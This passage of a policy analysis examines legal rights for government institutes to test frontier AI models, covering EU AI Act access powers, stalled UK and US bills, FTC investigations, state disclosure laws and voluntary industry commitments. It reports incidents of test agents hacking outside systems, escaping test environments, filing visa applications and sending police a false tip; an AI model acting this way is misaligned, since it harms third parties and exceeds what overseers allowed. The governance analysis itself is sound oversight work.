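Greater openness could show whether an institute softens its findings, but the institute would still have a reason to soften them. A legal right of access would weaken that reason, though defenders of consent fear that testers would get less than developers now give them voluntarily. The European Union has had legal powers of access since August 2026, and its early experience is the best evidence on this point, though there is little of it so far.

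### How the EU's powers work

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them. The procedure runs through four articles, which appear on the Commission's website as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

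1. The Commission asks the developer for documents that the Act requires it to draw up, or for other information needed to check compliance. The request must give a purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for misleading answers.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model, after consulting a board of national representatives. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, and for this it need not have sent a request for information first.
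3. The Commission demands access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests.
4. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.
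5. A developer that refuses access, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to misleading answers and to ignoring a measure. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, cut or raise the fine.

The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it uses its compulsory powers to request information, access or changes.

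The power to evaluate models began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. Detailed rules on using it followed on 10 August. The EU had amended the Act that July through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's edition, which marks amended passages, shows no change to any of the four articles.

### Whether the powers reach an unreleased model

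Article 92 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not specify whether the model must already be on the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If developers have duties during training, the AI Office can argue that it may check compliance then too.

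Some lawyers disagree. Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market". The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have argued this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The law firm CMS noted in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The exemption probably would cover a finished model that a developer has not yet launched, which is what UK AISI usually wants to see.

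Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in July that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they go on the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). But the Act makes the developer responsible for that evaluation. None of the four articles requires a company to submit each new model to the AI Office and delay its release while officials test it.

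Timing would be a problem even if the Commission's reading is right. Before it can test a model, the AI Office has to learn that the model exists, establish a ground for evaluating it, consult the board and issue a decision with a deadline. UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the EU procedure could easily take that long.

The European Commission has one power that it could clearly use before a launch. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules, lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act. This power to stop a release, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI has, does not give the AI Office any time to test the model.

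### What the AI Office has done so far

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and had found the office "very cooperative" until then. Virkkunen said some developers did not receive requests because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). The AI Office therefore still relies partly on cooperation, even though it can now compel answers.

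In October, Constantin relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received formal requests. The Commission was investigating them after their agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient. The office can evaluate a model for compliance only after it finds the answers to a formal request insufficient, so these requests may be a step towards the first evaluation. By early December, there was no public sign that the office had demanded access to a model under Article 92 or fined anyone for refusing it.

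It may also lack the staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), whereas UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts appointed in June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). But Virkkunen expected the EU's extra capacity to evaluate models to be ready only by 2027. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office had the powers it needed but lacked the political backing, money and expertise to use them immediately.

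### Who saw Mythos first

UK AISI tested Anthropic's first Mythos model and published its results in April 2026. The Commission would not say at the time whether the AI Office had access to the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Commission officials then held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, although OpenAI had offered them access to one of its own models (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier promised that once the powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

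In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to share Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. That was about five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and three months after it released Mythos 5 to selected partners. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office itself has tested any Mythos model.

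Britain, which relied on consent, got access to Mythos before the EU did. But the EU's powers did not yet apply for most of the five-month delay, so it was relying on consent too, and the delay is not evidence that compulsion deters developers. If anything, the timing is slight evidence that compulsion works, because ENISA got the model less than six weeks after the powers began, though The Next Web noted that the Commission had not said whether pressure led to the agreement. UK AISI's skill and its existing relationship with Anthropic probably explain more of Britain's lead than the difference in law does.

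Hurel reported in the June 2026 RUSI commentary that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access "because it is a regulator". Hurel named no company, but developers' decisions about access are partly consistent with this claim. Anthropic gave Mythos models to UK AISI, which cannot fine it, and to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act. OpenAI's offer to the Commission is evidence against the claim. If the reluctance is real, it is a reason to keep the tester separate from the body that imposes fines. It is a weaker reason to forgo a legal right to test, because that right is most useful when a developer is reluctant.

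### The British bill that never arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). Ministers planned a bill that would have required developers to hand their models to the institute for testing, but postponed it and never brought it to Parliament. A LabourList article urging the government to keep its promise, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), blamed "competing priorities".

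The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, but AI appeared in other bills. One would create a "sandbox" in which companies could try out products under controlled conditions. The government also carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the previous session (SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026)).

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Its main purpose is to ban the development of superintelligent AI. An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also "establish monitoring and control powers", so it goes well beyond a right to test. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that private members' bills, such as Sobel's, very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. The government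 declined to back Sobel's bill.

A more promising route opened in October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had tabled a new clause to the cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. As described, the clause would go further than the measures Narayan announced on 12 October and would be the closest a British government has come to putting a right of access before Parliament. But it would not require developers to submit each model before launch, and ministers have not presented it as doing so. In December Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests and called AI legislation "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*).

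### Bills in the US Congress

The American proposal closest to a right of access is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to run a testing programme for the most advanced systems. Developers would have to take part before deploying a system, and would face penalties of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

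Most of the bills from 2026 deal with other powers:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled in the House in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Companies would also have to report incidents. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions no right to test.
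- Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September to ban superintelligence would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", according to Sanders's Senate office. Such monitoring would presumably need access to unreleased models.
- The AI Security and Innovation Act, introduced in the House in June, would improve coordination between government and industry on AI risks. The summary in House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* includes no compulsory tests, and a technology trade association has endorsed the bill.

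None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### What an access law has to settle

Any country that wants a right of access has to make six choices, and the EU's rules show how far an existing law has settled each one.

| Choice | EU rule | What it leaves open |
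|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Poor answers to a request for information, or a systemic risk to investigate | No automatic test of each new model |
| Version and tools | Whatever suits the evaluation, which can include all the access the developer's employees have, and more | Whether a developer must make a safeguards-reduced version |
| Time | The Commission sets a deadline for granting access | How long testers get before launch |
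| Confidentiality | Experts must protect secrets; developers can be told to switch off logging | How to run tests based on classified information |
| Publication | No duty to publish an evaluation | Whether the public learns the result |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Whether a fine comes soon enough to matter |

The simplest approach would be to tie testing to the release itself, by requiring a developer to notify the institute and hand over a frontier model a fixed number of working days before offering it in the country. The law would need a public definition of a frontier model. It could use the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A threshold based on abilities would be more accurate, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the law covered it.

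A right triggered only by release would not cover models that a company uses only internally. In the incidents that led to the Commission's investigation, an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three organisations' systems, all during the companies' own tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of controls on internal deployment and training as a separate gap in British law. Parliament could close part of this gap by making the right also apply when a company starts to use a new model widely among its own staff.

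The EU's best-drafted rules cover the model versions and tools that testers can get. Under the July regulation, the European Commission may ask for model weights, source code, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. The list is open-ended, and developers must remove any technical constraint that would "materially impede" the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which matters because a slow or capped connection leaves testers with too few runs. These rules largely address the worry that developers would hand over only what a law names. But they do not mention versions with reduced safeguards. The Commission could ask for access to such a version if a developer's staff already use one, but it is less clear that it could make a developer train one.

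The law should guarantee testers a minimum period, such as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, and set a maximum so that an institute can't block a launch by never finishing. The period should start only when the developer has supplied everything the tester reasonably asked for. Otherwise, a company could use up the time by sending documents late. If the model changes substantially near the end, the institute should also get a few days to repeat its main tests on the final version.

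The Commission can have logging switched off to keep its testing confidential, while UK AISI has to negotiate for this. The rules for outside experts are stricter. The Commission must check an expert's security arrangements and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The contract check protects independence, but it could exclude some of the most experienced private testers, because they have usually worked with developers.

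An institute with a full right of access could still withhold its findings. An access law could therefore require it to publish a summary when the model launches. The summary would leave out details that would help an attacker, but would state which version the institute tested, for how long, and which tests it could not finish. The developer could correct errors and ask for secrets to be removed, but the institute would decide the final text.

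A fine deters a developer from refusing access only if the expected cost exceeds the value of an early launch. A developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion would face a maximum EU fine of €1.2 billion. If it thought it had a one-in-four chance of receiving that fine, the expected cost of refusing would be €300 million. If launching a month earlier would raise that month's revenue by 10%, or about €333 million, the developer would gain more by refusing. At a one-in-two chance, the expected cost would rise to €600 million, and the developer would do better to comply. A rule that a model can't go on sale until the developer has provided access would work more reliably than a fine, because the developer would lose sales from the first day. The rule need not give the tester a veto, since it could let the developer launch after the testing period whatever the results.

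### Jurisdiction, withheld releases and minimal compliance

The EU deals with foreign developers by regulating its own market. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament in May that Anthropic would come under the office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU, according to IAPP. The approach is weakest where a company does not offer its model in the EU. CMS thought it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that its developer had blocked in the EU but that someone used to hack European systems. A British law based on sales would have the same gap, and it could not overrule a request from Washington like the one of September 2026.

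Events in the EU offer some evidence against Reynolds's fear that companies would withhold their models from a country that legislates alone. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after the Commission's powers began and gave it to ENISA within about a week, which suggests that it was not retreating from European oversight. But this is only one case, and giving a model to an agency is different from selling it to the public. The EU is also a much larger market than Britain, so companies have more to lose by staying away. Britain could reduce the risk by letting the institute test alongside the developer's own staff and by accepting results from the American or European testers where they had already tested for the same things.

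Minimal compliance is harder to prevent. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to submit a report that the AI Act required about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository. Voluntary cooperation also fell short, since the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing restrictions could claim to have fixed the problem or switched to a different model. An institute with the right to test the replacement could check that claim.

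A law can compel a company to provide weights and servers more easily than it can make engineers explain an odd result, as Beim found with bankers. A country with a good voluntary arrangement would therefore do well to keep it and use the legal right only when a developer refuses access or offers too little. Narayan's warning against disturbing a mechanism that works applies most strongly to a law that would replace the voluntary agreements. If the law took effect only when those agreements failed, developers could still offer more than the minimum, and engineers could keep talking to testers as they do now. Companies might treat the legal minimum as the normal amount of access, but Parliament could make that less attractive by setting the minimum close to what the most cooperative developers already provide.

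## Legal powers to demand documents and testimony

A developer usually knows things about its model that no outside test would uncover, such as which internal tests went badly and which managers heard about them. Officials can get this information with a compulsory information power, a legal power to demand documents, data or testimony. American agencies use subpoenas, and British regulators send information notices. The EU's AI Office used such a power when it sent its first formal requests in August 2026.

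### What a subpoena can reach

With a subpoena, an investigator can get emails, test logs and draft reports, and can often question employees, who risk prosecution if they lie. But the company does not have to give the investigator a working model, and investigators make most demands after something has gone wrong.

Officials need documents or witnesses to find out whether anyone at the company warned before launch that a filter was failing, because testing the model would not reveal this. But if the developer never tested whether the model could guide a novice through a particular step in making a nerve agent, there is no record to demand, and officials can find out only by having the model tested.

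Answering some questions requires both testing a model and seeing the developer's internal records. When OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, METR had to rely on the company's word. An official with a subpoena could have obtained the internal results and compared them with METR's.

Companies can adapt to these powers by writing less down. A lawyer who expects a subpoena might tell engineers to discuss awkward results by phone. Investigators also have to know what to ask for, and often the best person to tell them is someone who has tested the model.

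### The American reporting duty

The United States briefly required AI developers to report test results. In an executive order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden told the commerce secretary to require regular reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or planned to. The companies had to report their training plans, their security, who held the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

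The order did not require any company to let the government run a model. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report results only from tests they had conducted, on subjects such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, so a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president gather information about the industries that supply national defence. A proposed Commerce Department rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September, quoted the president's power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. A broad reading of the power to inspect property might include running a model on the company's own servers, but the department did not claim this. The maximum fine for wilfully refusing is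 also small for companies of this size, at $10,000, although a person can also go to prison for up to a year.

The Commerce Department had already sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. Under the proposed rule, companies would have reported every quarter on any large training run planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. The answers would have been confidential, so the public would have learned little from them.

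The advance notice might have been more useful to testers than developers' answers. UK AISI may receive a model days before its release, whereas American officials would have known about some models before training began. But the reports would have gone to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, not to the institute that tests models.

The legal basis could be challenged. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that Biden had used a Cold War defence law for an order that also dealt with discrimination and job losses. Commerce kept closer to the statute in its proposal, arguing that makers of military equipment would build these models into their products and needed them to be reliable.

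The argument soon lost its practical importance because Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, before Commerce had made the rule final. According to CIO Dive, he considered the duty to submit safety tests too burdensome and bad for innovation. A president can revoke a reporting duty that a predecessor created by order, so a lasting duty would need an act of Congress.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

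Less than two years later, American officials again demanded safety documents, this time under consumer law. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency had opened its investigation that summer, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

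The FTC can investigate "unfair or deceptive" business practices in most industries, so it needs no new law to investigate AI developers. If a company ignores a demand for documents or testimony, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it. A developer that advertises strong safeguards while its own tests show them failing may have deceived its customers. A developer that makes no claims about its safeguards is harder to accuse of deception, but the FTC could still argue that it treated customers unfairly. Such investigations could therefore make companies vaguer in public about their safeguards.

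On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

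That warning came in a filing that securities law requires before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the filing also covered models that had escaped testing. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so a developer that goes public has a new reason to disclose risks that could hurt its share price, but much less reason to disclose dangers to other people.

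*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC, and that press reports carried no response from Anthropic. By early December there was no public sign of a complaint, a settlement or any findings, which is unsurprising because such investigations often take more than a year.

Even if the FTC obtained useful documents, it might not be able to share them with CAISI. The FTC Act restricts who can see subpoenaed documents, and the main exceptions are for Congress and for law enforcement bodies that promise to keep them confidential. CAISI is not a law enforcement body, so it would probably need the company's permission.

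On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. An Anthropic model had also sent police in Philadelphia a false murder tip. The next day, Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson helps lead, responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately. The task force said this was "not optional" but cited no statute and named no penalty, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

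The task force has assigned one of its leaders to build a reporting system. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first formal meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. For now, a company that does not disclose an incident is more at risk of angering the administration than of any defined penalty.

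### Disclosure laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by requiring large developers to disclose safety information even when they are not under investigation. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes the Illinois act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026.

| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must disclose | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
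| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety protocols | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with more duties from 2028 | A statement filed with the state's emergency agency, then a published framework | The framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to them |

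Under the California law, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must describe in its report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer that had shut out every outside tester would have to say so or risk a fine of up to $1 million for a false statement. But "extent" is vague, and a company could comply without revealing that an institute had asked for two more weeks of testing and not received them.

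California's narrow definition of a reportable incident mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A test model filling in visa forms would probably not count. The White House task force's demand is much broader, but California can penalize developers that fail to report.

The state laws also protect some employees who volunteer information that officials would not know to demand. California bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. An engineer who comes forward can explain what a document means, help that Beim thought bank supervisors could not get by confrontation.

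### Ofcom's notices

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has the strongest powers in Britain to demand information about AI products. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can send a company an information notice, interview its staff, and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. Failing to comply can be a crime, and Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to run a test or demonstration and let officials watch remotely, which comes close to a right to test, although the company still operates the system.

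Ofcom has had trouble enforcing information notices abroad. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering one, after 4chan's lawyer had said the site would not pay. A large developer with British customers and staff would find it harder to refuse a notice.

Ofcom's powers also cover only some of the risks from AI. It enforces rules on illegal content and harm to children in online services. In February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the act did not cover chatbots that neither searched the live web nor connected users with each other. Ministers have since taken powers to close that gap. But an unreleased model has no users, and rules on online content do not cover whether it can hack a power station.

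UK AISI has no legal power to demand information from developers. It can't demand test results or summon an engineer, and it has no right to be told that a new model exists. In a letter of 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

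### Separating the tester from the body that compels

Parliament could give UK AISI itself the power to demand documents and testimony, but developers' engineers might then be less candid with its testers. Alternatively, Parliament could give that power to a separate body, for use against developers who don't cooperate, while the institute's own work with developers stays voluntary.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the classic case for combining cooperation with sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and become harsher only when persuasion fails. They pictured the options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and the loss of a licence at the top. Cynical firms will exploit a regulator that can only persuade, but punishing every lapse makes willing firms resentful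 and secretive. If firms know the regulator can take harsher measures, most will cooperate and it will seldom need to use them.

Britain has voluntary pre-release testing but almost no powers to back it up. The United States has something close to the harshest possible sanction, as the export directive of June 2026 showed, but few milder ones. A very harsh sanction does little to deter small failures, because nobody believes a government would shut down a company's main product over a late document. A formal demand for records would be a useful step between voluntary cooperation and a shutdown.

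Ayres and Braithwaite assumed a single regulator, which knows how a firm has behaved when it decides whether to get tougher. If one body tests and another enforces, only the tester knows which developer stalled, and it can't act on that knowledge. The tester has to give the enforcer some of this information, but it is hard to decide how much.

American aviation offers a precedent. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of admitting them to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes the names, and federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Pilots and other aviation workers have since sent in more than two million reports.

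That protection would be weaker in AI. Removing a company's name does little to hide its identity when only a handful of companies make frontier models. An enforcer that had heard about a flaw informally would also know which documents to demand, even if it could not use the tester's notes. The law would have to bar enforcers from following up such leads as well as from using the notes.

A workable rule would let the institute report a developer's conduct to the enforcer, but not what its engineers said in confidence. The institute could report that a company had refused access, sent the model late or withheld the version testers asked for. It would also have to report any immediate danger to life. The enforcer would then make its own demands and gather its own evidence. This arrangement would pose little risk to a developer that cooperated.

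Published findings would still reach the enforcer. Any regulator can read UK AISI's report on the July incident and use it to question Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives developers more reason to want mild wording. In the earlier model of the decision to publish, an enforcer's backing lowers the risk of losing access and so makes the tester more willing to publish. But if developers found less visible ways to punish reports that led to subpoenas, and the risk rose back to 7%, the expected loss would be 6.3. That exceeds the finding's value of 6, so the tester would not publish.

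There is some evidence that developers keep sharing information even when an enforcement agency is in contact with the institute or investigating them. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that UK AISI "co-ordinates and often speaks to" Ofcom, and developers have kept sharing models with the institute. That contact may not worry them much, since Ofcom has no authority over most of what the institute tests for. Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications is stronger evidence, because it came about a week after the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the company. But Anthropic had good reason to think the incidents would become public anyway. Admitting to them is also different from an engineer telling a tester, weeks before launch, that a filter may not work.

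The two bodies would also have to be separate in practice. Ofcom is independent of ministers, while UK AISI sits in the Cabinet Office, so Britain already has much of the structure it would need. The American bodies are less separate. CAISI is in the same department as the export-control bureau, and the FTC's chair helps run the task force. A developer there could reasonably assume that what it tells one official will reach the others.

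## Common testing terms and independent testers

By December 2026 neither Parliament nor Congress had given an institute a legal right to test models. Without a new law, several developers could still accept the same testing conditions at once, so that none could quietly offer less than its rivals, or someone other than the developer could choose and pay the tester. Developers have signed several joint texts since 2024, but none of the three most important texts commits them to give a government institute a model before release.

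### Why separate deals favour developers

CAISI has a separate agreement with each of five developers, and UK AISI also arranges access company by company. A developer that negotiates alone can claim special circumstances, such as a tight launch date or an unusually sensitive model. The institute can't easily respond by citing what rivals provide, because those terms are confidential. If one company offers four days of testing with every filter on, outsiders can't know that another offered three weeks.

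A company that waits three weeks for outside tests may launch after a rival that waits three days, so even a willing company has reason not to go first. Common testing terms would remove most of that disadvantage. Public terms would also make a refusal easy to spot, because reporters could ask every company whether the institute had the model for the agreed period. Secret terms, such as those in the White House framework that Forlini described, lose much of this effect.

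The earlier model of the decision to publish can show the effect on *q*, the added risk of losing access. In that example the tester kept quiet about a finding worth 6, because *q* was 0.1 and future access was worth 90. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the report angers the developer, and a 50% chance that an angry developer cuts off access:

*q* = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 90 = 9

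Common terms would not make the developer any less angry, but to retaliate it would have to break a public promise that its rivals were keeping. If that halved the chance of retaliation:

*q* = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5

The tester now publishes. It would do so as long as fewer than one in three angry developers retaliated.

If common terms set no minimum length for a test, an angry developer could still shorten later tests. In the earlier example, this deterred the tester as much as complete withdrawal did.

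### Three texts that developers have signed

| Text | Who signed | Outside testing | If a signer breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first and 20 later, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | Signers consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate" | No penalty |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | More than 20 companies; Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security | Independent evaluators test for systemic risks, with exceptions, and get "appropriate access" | No separate fine, but the company must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act |
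| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work | No penalty |

Britain and South Korea secured the 2024 commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signers promised to assess their models' risks before release and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised to consider, where appropriate, evaluations by independent testers, their "home governments" and other bodies those governments considered suitable. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for most frontier developers is the United States. An American company's duty to consider a British government test therefore depends on the US government's approval. UK AISI found in September 2026 that the US government can object quickly.

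Even so, the commitments made Google's conduct easier to challenge. British parliamentarians who accused the company of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro could cite a text that Google and its rivals had signed.

The EU code is much more demanding. A signer must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the signer has searched for an evaluator and found none. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define "appropriate access". A signer could argue that prompts and answers are enough for a test that the evaluator thinks requires fine-tuning.

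Another clause in the code bears directly on *q*. Signers must give some independent evaluators access to released models and may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This protects a tester from a lawsuit or a blocked account, but it does not clearly protect one that the developer declines to hire for its next model.

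The AI Act backs the code, so the code isn't evidence that common terms work without a statute. A company that ignores the code risks closer attention from the AI Office, which has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

### The White House accord

Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

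1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors.

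The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the companies' deadlines "binding" but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

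An audit of controls differs from a test of a model, because an auditor could confirm that a filter is running and that staff read its alerts without ever trying to get past the filter. The companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023 promised something closer to UK AISI's work. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to develop a red-teaming programme, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases.

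Each company also hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the rules that produced many false reports. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined, so two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

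Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, complains more broadly in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

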